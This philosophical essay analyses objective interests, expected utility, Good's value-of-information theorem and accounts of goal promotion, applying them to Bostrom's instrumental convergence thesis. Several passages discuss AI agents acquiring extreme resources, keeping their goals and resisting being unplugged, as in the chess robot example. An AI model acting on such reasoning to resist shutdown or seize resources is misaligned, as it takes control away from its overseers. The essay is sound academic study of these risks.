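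In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's theory is least successful with things that are good for someone for their own sake. Clear fluids, by contrast, are good for Lonnie only because they restore his health. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, though it is only playing boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival nearby, and listening to music is good for him in itself. Zhuang asks how we could know that an idealised David would want him to go.

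Zhuang thinks every answer is unsatisfactory. If we can't know, the theory seems to rest on an unexplained personal desire, and Zhuang suspects it is circular. If we know because David already loves music, what is good for him depends on his present state of mind. If we know only because the *idealised* David would love music, the actual David may have no feeling for it, and it is odd to say that a festival he wouldn't enjoy would be good for him.

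The charge of circularity is not very convincing, because facts about David could determine what his idealised self would want even if nobody else could work it out. The complaint about David's present state of mind also seems to ask for more independence than Railton promised. He wanted interests to be independent of people's opinions about them, and loving music is not an opinion about one's interests. The complaint about the idealised David's tastes is more serious. Railton can reply that A+ takes into account A's actual tastes, as Lonnie-Plus does, and A's ability to acquire new ones. But if David could learn to love music with a year's effort, Railton's definition doesn't settle whether A+ should judge the year worthwhile by David's present tastes or by the tastes he would acquire.

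Railton himself raises the worry that idealising someone by giving them all that information might change their psychology so much that we would learn little about the original person. He points out that even asking people about their preferences can change them, and concludes that we should be careful in attributing interests, not that there are none. This is reasonable if interests depend on facts about the actual person, because a failed attempt to measure those interests need not change them.

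Some philosophers avoid these problems by not idealising desires at all. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, argues that a person's well-being consists in getting what they actually desire. He rejects two common reasons for appealing to informed desires instead: that desires based on false beliefs shouldn't count, and that desires we lack only because we are missing a true belief should count.

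*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood, 2005) shows how the simpler view can deal with ignorance. Suppose you are thirsty and want to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. Heathwood counts only *basic* desires, desires for things for their own sake. Satisfying one adds its intensity to your welfare, and frustrating one subtracts it. Say your thirst has an intensity of 5 and the illness would frustrate other desires with a total intensity of 12. Drinking then gives 5 − 12 = −7, and staying thirsty gives −5. Drinking is therefore worse for you overall, even though quenching your thirst is good in itself. We can calculate this from your actual desires and the facts about the river, without asking what an idealised you would want.

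The dispute continues. For example, Fumagalli (2025) defends informed-preference theories against their main critics in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*.

### Correcting the beliefs and keeping the goals

The robot's objective interest at the junction resembles Heathwood's calculation, because finding it means correcting the robot's beliefs about the consequences of its acts without changing its final goals. Sobel discusses this more limited use of information. In Williams's case of the man who mistakes petrol for gin, the man is wrong only about the means, and correcting him would not change his desire for a gin and tonic. Sobel also describes Donald Hubin's view, which relies only on the intrinsic desires people actually have. Hubin takes disappointment at getting something as a sign that you never desired it for its own sake.

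Let *u* be the agent's utility function, and let *C*(*o* | *a*) be the chance of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*. The extent to which an act serves the agent's goals is

V(*a*) = Σ *C*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*),

where the sum is over all the possible outcomes. The act with the highest V, which uses the environment's chances in place of the agent's credences, is in the agent's objective interest.

For example, suppose Lonnie gives recovery by tomorrow a utility of 10, the taste of milk 2 and the taste of clear fluids −1. His chance of recovering by tomorrow is 0.1 if he drinks milk and 0.8 if he drinks clear fluids. Milk then has a value of 0.1 × 10 + 2 = 3, and clear fluids 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, so he has an objective interest in clear fluids. But if his credences in recovering are 0.7 with milk and 0.5 with clear fluids, he will calculate 9 for milk and 4 for clear fluids, and drink the milk.

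Several of the objections don't apply to this narrower notion. Information can change which drink Lonnie chooses but not his utility function, so there is no idealised self with different tastes whose wishes might be foreign to him. Enoch's challenge is also easy to answer. Whether Lonnie's beliefs about milk are true doesn't depend on what he thinks, so correcting them is like servicing a watch to keep it accurate.

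Zhuang's David is also easier to handle. If enjoyment is one of his final goals and he would enjoy the festival, going would serve that goal even if he has never cared for music. Zhuang objects to a similar reply on the grounds that it makes happiness or pleasure the only thing good in itself, but our reply assumes only that enjoyment is *one* of David's final goals. If the festival would serve none of his final goals, he has no objective interest in going, even if an idealised David would love it.

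Assuming that an agent's utility function already gives every outcome a number removes the problem of first kisses without showing how to solve it. Someone who has no settled preference between two unfamiliar lives may have no utility function that compares them. We would also need to know which of a person's wants are final goals. If Lonnie wants milk only because he thinks it will settle his stomach, its taste should not get a utility of its own. Better information about drinks would not solve these problems, because they concern what an agent's goals are.

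Correcting an agent's beliefs can still change the facts that bear on its interests. Suppose Lonnie would buy a bottle of plain water and then not drink it, because he falsely believes it would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would drink it. Whether buying the water serves the actual Lonnie depends on what is likely to happen given his false belief, so he would do better to buy 7-Up. As with the robot that wanted to be surprised, we therefore can't always discover an agent's interest by informing it and watching what it does.

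This narrower notion fits the convergence thesis better than Railton's does. Railton expects people to have similar interests to the extent that they and their circumstances are similar. He says that since people's intrinsic interests differ, we need not assume that they share instrumental ones. Defenders of convergence can agree, but they claim that agents with different final goals often share instrumental interests anyway, because their circumstances are alike in the relevant ways. If one dehydrated traveller wants to climb a mountain tomorrow and another wants to finish a novel, both will probably do better if they drink clear fluids tonight.

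### Serving an agent's goals and benefiting the agent

Railton intended his account to explain what is good *for* a person, but an objective interest in the instrumental sense doesn't have to be good for the agent. Suppose Lonnie gives recovery a utility of only 2 and everything else stays the same. Milk then has a value of 0.1 × 2 + 2 = 2.2 and clear fluids 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6, so milk serves his goals better. It would still keep him ill for longer, and many people would say it was bad for him.

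Self-sacrifice makes the difference between objective interests and well-being clearer. If a firefighter's overriding final goal is to save a child, she may have an objective interest in entering a burning building that will kill her. Sobel notes that philosophers who base well-being on desires usually count only some of a person's desires, partly to allow for informed self-sacrifice. Those who base reasons on desires have generally seen no need for such a limit.

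Heathwood discusses a man whose goal is to be badly off. The man feels guilty about past crimes and wants to punish himself with an arduous, boring and insignificant job. He finds one and becomes miserable. This is awkward for a theory on which getting what you want is good for you, though Heathwood argues that his theory can handle it. It is no problem for an account of instrumental interests, because the job serves the man's goal by making him miserable.

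In Heathwood's theory, getting what you want benefits you only if you still want it when you get it. If you want fame today but no longer care about it when you become famous tomorrow, you don't benefit from having that earlier desire fulfilled. A utility function over outcomes need not include this condition. A gardener may want an oak to stand in a field two hundred years from now, and planting an acorn serves that goal even though the gardener will be dead by then.

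Greaves and Lederman give further reasons for separating preferences from well-being. A theory that counts every preference may count things that have nothing to do with the person's well-being. People's preferences may also be circular, like those of the agent who keeps travelling between Memphis, New York and Chicago, but a ranking of situations by how good they are for someone can't be. Circular preferences are also a problem for instrumental interests, because the formula for V needs a utility function and no utility function can represent them.

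An agent can have instrumental interests even if nothing is good or bad for it. Omohundro's chess robot might have no feelings and no welfare, but it would still have an objective interest in staying switched on.

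## Which facts count, and the value of information

Suppose a lottery sells a million tickets at $2 each, and ticket 17 will win the only prize, $1,000,000, in tomorrow's draw. Does someone who wants money have an objective interest today in buying ticket 17? That depends on whether "the facts" include the result of the draw or only each ticket's chance of winning.

### Outcomes or chances

On the *outcome definition*, an act is in an agent's objective interest if it would actually lead to a better outcome than the alternatives. On the *chance definition*, it is in the agent's objective interest if it has the highest V, its expected utility calculated from the objective chances at the time of choice. These chances, like those in Railton's uranium example, don't depend on anyone's state of mind.

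On the outcome definition, buying ticket 17 is in your interest. On the chance definition it is a bad buy, because a one-in-a-million chance of $1,000,000 is worth only $1 on average. Insurance can be in your interest on the chance definition but not on the outcome definition. Suppose an uninsured house has a utility of 100 if it stays standing and 0 if it burns down, the chance of a fire is 0.01, and full insurance guarantees you 99.5. Going uninsured has an expected utility of 0.99 × 100 = 99, so insuring is in your interest on the chance definition. On the outcome definition, it is in your interest only if the house will burn down.

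*What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) describes the objectively best decision as the one an ideal observer would advise and hope that you choose. An observer who could see the future would hope you bought ticket 17 and saved the premium, so the outcome definition has some merit. But that definition would also make convergence very easy to establish. Buying ticket 17 would help with almost any goal that money can help with, but we can't infer from this how many people will buy it.

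A more serious problem is that the facts this definition needs may not exist. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, raises this problem for objective consequentialism, the moral theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Only one of the available acts happens, so to compare it with the others we need to know what *would* have happened if they had been done instead. Suppose you help someone across the street instead of going to the pub. If you had gone to the pub, how would the next coin toss have landed? Hájek thinks it is laughable to insist on either heads or tails. He takes both claims to be false. On Stalnaker's view they are indeterminate, so they still aren't true.

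Ticket 17 seems easier because the draw takes place whether or not you buy the ticket. But even trivial acts can affect which children people conceive, and so who exists for the rest of history. Hájek doubts that there is any truth about how all those further chance events would have gone. He doesn't think determinism helps much, because "going to the pub" doesn't specify the exact millisecond of your arrival, and a difference of one millisecond could change everything that follows.

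Hájek also describes a psychopath who considers wiring a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that heads would kill billions of people. It isn't true that they would die if he did this, since the coin might land tails. The outcome definition therefore doesn't imply that wiring the device is against the interest of an agent who wants people to live. We could count exposure to the risk as a bad outcome in itself, but Hájek objects that this leaves out the badness of the deaths that might follow. The chance definition gives those deaths a weight of one half.

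The chance definition also has a problem. In an example from *objective and subjective consequentialism*, a die lies under a cup with the six facing up, but you don't know this. You can pay $6 to have someone lift the cup, and you win $12 if the die shows a six. On your evidence, the expected winnings are only $2. But the die has already landed, so the chance of a six is now 1, and paying is in your interest on either definition. Just before the throw, the chance was one in six, so paying was not in your interest on the chance definition. Your interest therefore changed when the die came to rest, although you saw nothing change.

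If the world is deterministic, the chance definition may also be equivalent to the outcome definition, because the present state of the world and the laws of nature would give every future event a chance of 0 or 1. One reply is that dice and houses still have chances between 0 and 1 when we describe them in less detail than physics does. The definition would then have to specify a level of description, since the same throw could have a chance of one in six at one level and 0 at another. Even so, the chance definition suits the convergence thesis better, because it gives sensible answers about insurance and the doomsday coin, and because Bostrom writes about what would increase an agent's *chances* of success.

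### Ten miners and two shafts

The two definitions agree about anything that has already happened, such as how the die landed. But an agent may not know what happened, and a case in *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) shows how far its interests can then differ from its belief-relative reasons. The case comes from Derek Parfit, who credited Donald Regan. Ten miners are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and flood water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block neither, both shafts will half fill and only the lowest miner will drown.

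| Act | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if they are in B | Expected number saved with even credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose a rescuer's only goal is to save as many miners as possible, and each life adds 1 to her utility. If she thinks the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, she has a belief-relative reason to block neither. This remains her best choice, given her beliefs, as long as her credence that they are in A is between 0.1 and 0.9. But blocking neither is never in her objective interest, because blocking the shaft the miners are in would save all ten. She is therefore certain that her most sensible choice is not the one that would serve her goal best, whereas the robot at the junction thought that turning left was probably best.

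Kolodny and MacFarlane use this case to argue against *objectivism*, the view that we ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts. G. E. Moore had defended objectivism by arguing that we can be justified in saying someone ought to do something if it is probably the best act. This doesn't help with the rescuer, who knows that blocking neither isn't best. It also fails for a driver at a blind junction on a country road. Speeding through is probably the best act, because there is probably no car coming, but the driver shouldn't do it. Kolodny and MacFarlane quote Allan Gibbard's explanation that objective oughts only rank the options, while a sensible choice also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. If the worst that could happen at the junction were driving through a puddle, speeding might be fine.

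Gibbard's point applies to the ranking of acts, but V gives more than a ranking. Blocking shaft A has a V of 10 if the miners are in A and 0 if they are in B. Weighting these values by the rescuer's credences gives an average of 5, the figure in the last column. Her belief-relative reasons therefore depend on how well each act would serve her goal in each environment she considers possible, and she can work them out without knowing which one she is in.

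Kolodny and MacFarlane don't think we can solve the puzzle by giving "ought" one objective and one subjective sense. They imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but understands the water better than the rescuer does. He knows that a clay wall will collapse if she leaves both shafts open, and that blocking A would now save nine for certain, while either alternative would save ten or none. He tells her to block A. That isn't the best act given all the facts or given her evidence, so we seem to need a third sense of "ought", and more for similar cases. They argue instead that we can't always infer "we ought to block A" from "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A" and "the miners are in A". This dispute is about the word "ought". Each body of information supports its own calculation, but the mine and the rescuer's goal still determine how many lives each act would save.

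### Good's theorem

Now suppose the rescuer can look down the shafts before choosing, without delay or risk. She would find the miners and block the right shaft, so the expected number saved rises from 9 to 10. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a general theorem that an agent maximising expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. Torsell (2024) sets out the short proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

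Let H₁, H₂, … be the hypotheses that the agent is unsure about, E₁, E₂, … the possible results of the observation, and *u*(*i*, *j*) the utility of act *j* if Hᵢ is true. Define

*f*(*j*, *k*) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ and Eₖ) × *u*(*i*, *j*).

This is the part of act *j*'s expected utility that comes from the cases in which the observation would have result Eₖ. After seeing Eₖ, the agent will choose the act with the highest *f*(*j*, *k*), so the expected utility of looking first is Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*). If it doesn't look, it has to choose one act for all the cases, and the best it can expect is maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*). For each result, the act it would choose without looking does at most as well as the best act for that result. Adding up over all the results gives

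Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

The two sides are equal only if a single act is among the best whatever the agent sees.

For the rescuer, blocking A contributes 5 from the cases in which she would see the miners in A and 0 from those in which she would see them in B. Blocking B contributes 0 from the first set of cases and 5 from the second, and blocking neither contributes 4.5 from each. If she doesn't look, her best option is to block neither, for a total of 4.5 + 4.5 = 9. Looking lets her choose the best act in each set of cases, which raises the total to 5 + 5 = 10.

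Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question about why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Others had found similar results before Good. Torsell mentions L. J. Savage's 1954 proof and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, and draws attention to a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

The theorem relies on assumptions about the agent. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, notes that Savage and Good assumed the agent learns something for certain and updates its credences by conditionalisation (the usual Bayesian rule). He extends the result to agents who are unsure what they have learned. Bostrom adds that the usual model leaves out agents that value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, and agents whose minds others can read. For example, a bank clerk may be safer not knowing the combination of the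 safe if robbers can tell whether she knows it.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney states a version without mentioning any particular goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he represents choices as decision trees, in which some branches depend on the agent and others on chance. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, a probability distribution over final outcomes. An agent that accepts free information can ignore it and do what it would have done otherwise, so every lottery available without the information is still available with it.

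In the mine, looking adds two lotteries, one in which all ten miners certainly survive and one in which all ten certainly die, because someone who knows where they are can deliberately block the wrong shaft. A murderer who wanted as many deaths as possible could expect only five without looking, but could guarantee ten by looking first. If looking were free, agents with opposite goals would both want to do it, which is the kind of agreement the convergence thesis predicts.

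### Information in a fixed environment

Tarsney takes the probabilities on a tree's chance branches as given in advance, and when he discusses information, he has the agent choose by its initial information. For the rescuer, the branches "miners in A" and "miners in B" therefore each have a probability of one half. But the miners are already in one of the shafts. Suppose it is A. If we use the objective chances instead, "miners in A" has a probability of 1, and "ten saved for certain" is available without looking, since blocking A would produce it. Looking then adds nothing to the set.

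The same is true of any environment in which the relevant facts are fixed. If a policy begins with an observation, that observation has only one possible result in that environment, so the policy leads to one definite series of acts. A policy that performs the same acts without observing anything does just as well, and better if observing hinders the goal. So for any goal that doesn't include knowledge itself, the best policy needs no observation.

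Information is the hardest case for the claim that interests don't depend on beliefs. It is a familiar example of something useful for almost any goal, yet it appears to have no value until we take the agent's ignorance into account. The value of a free look to the rescuer is 1 if her credence that the miners are in A is 0.5. It falls to 0.5 if her credence is 0.95, and to 0 if she is certain. These figures are the same wherever the miners are.

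Events that are still open are an exception. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin in an hour, and an agent will win a prize if it names the right side, either now or after seeing the coin land. Even if the agent knew every present fact and every chance, it would have a 0.5 chance of winning if it answered now, but it would be certain to win if it waited. It therefore has an objective interest in watching the coin under the chance definition, but not under the outcome definition, because it could win now by naming the side that will come up.

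Information can also have value across a class of environments that doesn't depend on anyone's credences. Suppose a mining authority must write one rule for a long series of floods, with the miners in shaft A half the time and in shaft B half the time. Any rule that doesn't involve looking saves at most nine miners per flood on average, while "look, then block the right shaft" saves ten.

Hosiasson used frequencies in a similar way. Torsell explains that the first of Hosiasson's two arguments concerns the gains a bettor would *in fact* make over many bets, assuming the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies. In an example adapted from hers, a card is drawn from a pack of 52 that includes twelve court cards (jacks, queens and kings). Ten of the 52 cards, including two court cards, have marks on the back. A bet wins 3.5 units on a court card and loses 1 on any other. If each card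 comes up once, someone who bets every time gains 12 × 3.5 − 40 = 2 units. Someone who looks at the backs and skips the marked cards gains 10 × 3.5 − 32 = 3 units.

The result depends on which environments are in the class. If miners always sheltered in shaft A, the rule "block A" would save ten every time and looking would add nothing. Bostrom's definition of convergence refers to "a wide range of situations", which we can read in two ways. If we judge a single policy by its results over the whole range, looking first often does best. But if we take each situation separately, with its facts fixed, there is always some policy without looking that does at least as well.

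### What an informed adviser would want

Railton's idealised adviser seems to confirm this. If the adviser knows that the miners are in A, she will want the rescuer to block A. Telling the rescuer to look first would be a roundabout way to save the same ten people.

But whether the rescuer can follow a recommendation that nobody gives her may depend on what "can" means. Schwarz compares two people who would each choose a shaft because they like its letter. One likes "A" and would happen to save the miners, while Bob likes "B" and would fail. It would be strange to conclude that only the first person *can* save them. Schwarz thinks that both can in an "effective" sense, which roughly means that a successful act is available to them, but that neither can in a "transparent" sense, which roughly means being able to choose that act knowing that it will succeed. If the adviser considers only what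 the rescuer can transparently do, the adviser should want her to look, since looking raises the number she can knowingly save from nine to ten. But what someone can transparently do depends on what they know.

The adviser may also have to recommend looking because it affects what the rescuer will do later. Suppose the sandbags won't arrive for an hour, so the rescuer can only choose now whether to look. If she doesn't look, she will block neither shaft and save nine miners, but if she does, she will save ten. Looking is therefore in her objective interest, even though the miners' position is fixed. A second rescuer who already knows that the miners are in A will save ten either way, so she gains nothing by looking.

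These two rescuers have the same goal and face the same flood, but their interests differ because their beliefs differ. This is consistent with the earlier conclusion that agents with the same goals in the same environment have the same interests, as long as the environment includes the effects of their beliefs. The first rescuer's ignorance of where the miners are affects whether looking would help, because it determines what she will do with the sandbags, but her opinion about looking has no effect.

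An ignorant agent doesn't always have an interest in more evidence, either. Suppose the rescuer has even credences and can get a free report on the miners' location that is right 95% of the time. She should get it, because blocking the shaft it names will save 9.5 miners on average. But if the report is wrong, she will save none instead of the nine she would have saved without it. Good's theorem is about the expected value of evidence, and the actual result can be worse.

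### What an all-knowing agent would still need

We can sort Bostrom's five convergent goals by asking which would still be useful to an agent that knew every present fact. Self-preservation would still be useful, because the chess robot can't play while it is unplugged, however much it knows. Goal-content integrity would be too, because a robot that stopped caring about chess would use its knowledge for something else.

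Most resource acquisition passes as well, because an agent that knows how to build a hospital still needs bricks. But some of Bostrom's arguments for *unlimited* acquisition depend on the agent being uncertain. If the agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips has already made them correctly, another check can't improve the result, and an agent that knew this wouldn't need the extra resources. Bostrom also imagines a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet but collects resources from the rest of the universe. It might use them for defences, or for computers that work out better ways to run the planet. An all-knowing agent wouldn't need the computers, but it could still need the defences if there were a real chance of an attack.

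Similarly, only part of the value of technological perfection depends on ignorance. An agent that knew everything could still use a more efficient machine, but it would not need research to design one. Cognitive enhancement is useful almost entirely because agents are ignorant, including of what follows from facts they already have. An agent that knew every present fact and everything that followed from those facts would still need to observe how chance events turned out, but it could decide in advance how to respond to each result.

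All actual agents are ignorant of a great deal, so we can reasonably expect information and intelligence to be widely useful to them. Unlike the arguments for survival and resources, this argument needs a premise about what agents know. Even if the premise is true, the agents with the most to gain from information may not look for it. Suppose the miners are in A, but a rescuer is certain that they are in B. A free look would save ten lives, but she calculates that it is worth nothing because she is already certain. If she doesn't look, she will block B and save nobody.

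## What it takes for an act to promote a goal

Blocking the right shaft would help a rescuer who wants to save the miners, and taking the open corridor would help the robot reach a good room. Philosophers say that an act like this *promotes* the agent's goal. Sharadin argues that the case for convergence depends on what promotion is and fails on both main accounts. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument about resources as follows.

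1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to try to acquire extreme levels of physical resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, trying to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to try to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

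He accepts that such a reason would be dangerous, since an agent that acquired so much could leave none for people. He also accepts the premise about reasons, which is an instance of *promotionalism*. To show how this premise allows reasons to converge, he imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the presser's goals. Every agent, whatever its goals, would have a reason to press the button and keep pressing it.

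DiPaolo and Behrends (2015), in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, describe a broader view called Humean promotionalism, on which someone has a reason to do something if and only if it promotes one of their desires. Raz (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, denies that having a goal is or provides a reason, though he thinks worthwhile goals can affect the reasons we have. If he is right, an agent with a worthless goal might lack a reason to pursue the means to it but pursue them anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we should similarly expect some difference between what agents have reason to do and what it would be rationally coherent for them to do.

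The premise about reasons refers to only *one* of the agent's goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that something can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals taken together. If the chess robot also wants its owner to sleep, staying on all night would serve one goal and hinder the other. The argument's conclusion is therefore only that a reason exists, which other reasons may outweigh. Sharadin suspects that reasons to acquire extreme resources are usually very weak, but he sets this aside and asks whether the premise about resources is true.

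That premise is intuitive. Energy is useful for almost anything, and an agent with more than it needs can sell the surplus and buy something else. But the conclusion might be a reason never to build such machines, so he thinks we shouldn't accept it without defining what it means to promote a goal.

### More likely than what?

On a *probabilistic* account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than some baseline. If G is the achievement of the goal, pr(G | *a*) is its probability given that the agent does *a*, and B is the baseline, then *a* promotes the goal if and only if

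pr(G | *a*) > B.

Schroeder suggested using the probability of success if the agent does nothing as the baseline. This gives the right answer about umbrellas, since opening one in the rain makes you more likely to stay dry than doing nothing, but opening one under a canopy doesn't. Sharadin's counterexample is Artie, who has applied for a job at Princeton. The department will hire him if he does nothing, but will reject him if he does anything, even follow up on his application. Doing nothing is the only way he can promote his goal. But on Schroeder's baseline it doesn't promote his goal, because doing nothing can't make success more likely than it would be if he did nothing.

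Finlay's baseline is the probability of success if the agent doesn't do the act. Suppose Artie will get a job if he writes to the department chair or the dean, but not if he writes to the college president, and that he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the chair. His probability of success is then 1 whether or not he writes to the chair. So on Finlay's baseline, writing to the chair doesn't promote his goal, even though it guarantees him the job.

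A *temporal* baseline uses the probability of success just before the act. Artie now has the job and wants tenure. He may publish regularly, sporadically or never.

| Plan | Probability that he adopts it | Probability of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Publish sporadically | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Never publish | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Artie's probability of tenure before he chooses is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 0.911. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 0.75, so on the temporal baseline this plan works against his goal. Sharadin calls that absurd, because Artie has at least some reason to publish sporadically.

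"Absurd" seems too strong, because whether the sporadic plan helps depends on what we compare it with. If Artie would otherwise publish regularly, the plan cuts his probability of tenure by 0.2, and a friend could fairly warn him that it would hurt his chances. If he would otherwise publish nothing, the plan raises the probability by almost 0.75.

### Comparing one act with another

Sharadin therefore adopts a *contrastive* account, which he developed with Finnur Dellsén. On this account, doing *a* rather than *b* promotes a goal if and only if

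pr(G | *a*) > pr(G | *b*).

Whether an act promotes a goal depends on what the act is compared with. Writing to the chair promotes Artie's goal of getting the job compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the dean. Publishing sporadically promotes his goal of tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. When we say simply that an act promotes a goal, we leave the comparison to the context.

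If promotion is contrastive, so are instrumental reasons. Sharadin gives the example of Brett, who has a reason, for almost any goal he might have, to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. Brett sounds like a cannibal if we leave out the poison, but the full comparison should worry us only if we expect him to face that choice.

The premise about resources also needs an alternative for comparison. Trying to acquire extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but the corresponding reason is dangerous only when an agent must choose between those two options. Sharadin thinks agents would rarely face that choice, and that we could prevent it by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. A reason to acquire extreme rather than *moderate* resources would be dangerous in many situations, but he argues that most agents needn't have that reason. Someone who wants a stick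 of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class is better off without the million.

The argument depends less on the contrastive account than it seems to. The convergence thesis was meant to predict what agents would choose, and that depends on their alternatives on any account of promotion, as the example of the $20,000 plane ticket showed. The substantive claim is that moderate resources are enough for many goals, since a basic income would not satisfy an agent that could always use more.

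Sharadin considers such *open-ended* goals, including Bostrom's example of calculating the decimals of pi, and replies that Bostrom hasn't shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He also argues that *having* extreme resources could help with an open-ended goal even if *trying to get* them would not, because the attempt is harder and its failures can be more devastating. Gallow makes a similar argument about becoming a billionaire.

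How much this matters depends on the goal. Suppose a shopper with a dollar has a 0.99 chance of getting gum. If a fortune would guarantee the gum, but a failed attempt to get one would leave the shopper without gum, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99%. Now suppose an agent values each digit of pi equally and can safely calculate a trillion digits with the computers it has. Seizing more computers would let it calculate a hundred times as many, but if the attempt failed it would calculate none. On average, it calculates more digits by trying whenever the chance of success is above 1%. Sharadin's point about pursuit is strong for easy goals but can be weak for open-ended ones, especially if the agent is capable and faces little resistance.

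The example also shows why we can't always measure promotion by the probability of success. An agent can never finish calculating the decimals of pi, so its probability of success is 0 whatever it does. We can avoid this problem by comparing acts by V, their expected utility calculated from the environment's chances. Doing *a* rather than *b* serves an agent's goals if V(*a*) > V(*b*). This comparison also works for goals that can be achieved to different degrees.

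### Making the world fit the goal

Sharadin also considers a *fit-based* account, which he helped to develop but doesn't commit to in the paper. An agent with a goal tries to make the world match the goal. On the fit-based account, an act promotes a goal if the world in which the agent does it fits the goal better than the actual world did beforehand. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world in which it has counted 99% of them fits that goal better than one in which it has counted half.

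One attraction of this account is that it allows an agent to promote an impossible goal. For example, someone whose goal is to achieve nothing cannot succeed, because success would itself be an achievement. Still, they seem to get closer to this goal by frustrating one of their other goals.

Sharadin argues that the fit-based account doesn't support instrumental convergence either. Owning more resources doesn't make the world a better match for "every grain of sand is counted" or "I have a stick of gum" unless the goal itself mentions resources. A gum buyer with a million dollars who acquires one more is no closer to having gum. A defender could reply that the sand counter is more likely to finish with more resources, but Sharadin thinks this reply just relies on the probabilistic account and its baselines again.

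Whether he is right depends on how much of the future we include. If we look only at the moment after the act, ordinary preparations don't promote anything. Pocketing the car keys doesn't put chocolate in the shopper's hands, yet it is a standard example of something we have instrumental reason to do. If we include the whole future that follows the act, building a thousand counting machines leads to a world where more grains have been counted, so resources can promote the goal. But this requires facts about which future would follow, and Hájek doubts that such facts always exist. Sharadin acknowledges that defenders of the fit-based account usually combine it with probabilities.

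### Chances or credences

Sharadin doesn't specify whether pr stands for the environment's chances or the agent's credences. Most of his examples suggest chances. An umbrella full of holes doesn't promote staying dry, and because of what the department has done, Artie will get the job if he does nothing. But the passages he quotes from Bostrom refer both to an agent's "chances" and to what it "expects".

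The two readings can give different results for Artie. Suppose he doesn't know about the fix, and has a credence of 0.6 that he will get the job if he follows up and 0.4 if he does nothing. Measured by his credences, following up rather than doing nothing promotes his goal. But his chance of getting the job is 0 if he follows up and 1 if he does nothing, so measured by the chances, doing nothing rather than following up promotes his goal.

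If pr stands for chances, the argument's conclusion is about what would in fact serve agents, and an agent could have the reason without acting on it. If pr stands for credences, the conclusion is about belief-relative reasons. The premise about resources is then about what almost all superintelligent agents believe, and we can't establish it just by showing how useful energy is. Someone might support that premise with facts about energy but read the premise about reasons in terms of credences, since credences are a better guide to behaviour. The argument would then be invalid, because "promotes" would mean different things in the two premises.

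Credences also affect whether Sharadin's reassurances work. Suppose Brett's larder is full but he is convinced that everything in it is poisoned. He wrongly believes he must choose between people and poison, so his neighbours have cause to worry. Similarly, a basic income would not reassure an agent that didn't expect to receive it. But an agent might also leave resources alone because it wrongly believes that trying to get them would be dangerous. So if we read pr as credence, dangerous behaviour can be more or less likely, depending on what the agent believes.

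### Convergence as a claim about comparisons

Defenders of convergence can accept that promotion is contrastive and claim that, for most goals, doing *a* rather than *b* serves the goal. Tarsney's theorem about choices between two options, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, already has this form. So does the claim that turning right rather than left would serve three-quarters of the robot's possible goals.

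This is the best reply to Sharadin because it gives up the vague claim that a means promotes almost every goal and keeps a precise one that we can test. His question about Brett still applies, since the comparison matters only if agents face it. But some choices between two options are realistic, such as when the owner reaches for the plug and the chess robot may have to either let him pull it out or stop him, though it might also have time to ask him to wait.

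When there are more than two options, most goals can favour one act over the other in every pair without any act being best for most goals. Suppose a third of possible goals rank three acts in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, another third in the order *b*, *c*, *a*, and the rest in the order *c*, *a*, *b*. Two-thirds of goals then favour *a* over *b*, two-thirds favour *b* over *c*, and two-thirds favour *c* over *a*, but each act is best for only a third of them. To predict what most agents would choose from three acts, a defender of instrumental convergence has to show that one act is best for most goals.

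### Whether an agent has to keep its goals

Keeping a goal seems to promote it more clearly than acquiring resources does, because an agent that drops a goal will usually stop working toward it. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that an agent can nevertheless drop a goal without being irrational.

They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. They consider only means-rationality because defenders of convergence rely on it. Their argument has roughly these steps.

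1. An agent violates means-rationality only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has.
2. While an agent still has a goal, it has not yet failed to achieve the goal by dropping it.
3. Once it has dropped the goal, means-rationality no longer requires it to take any means to that goal.
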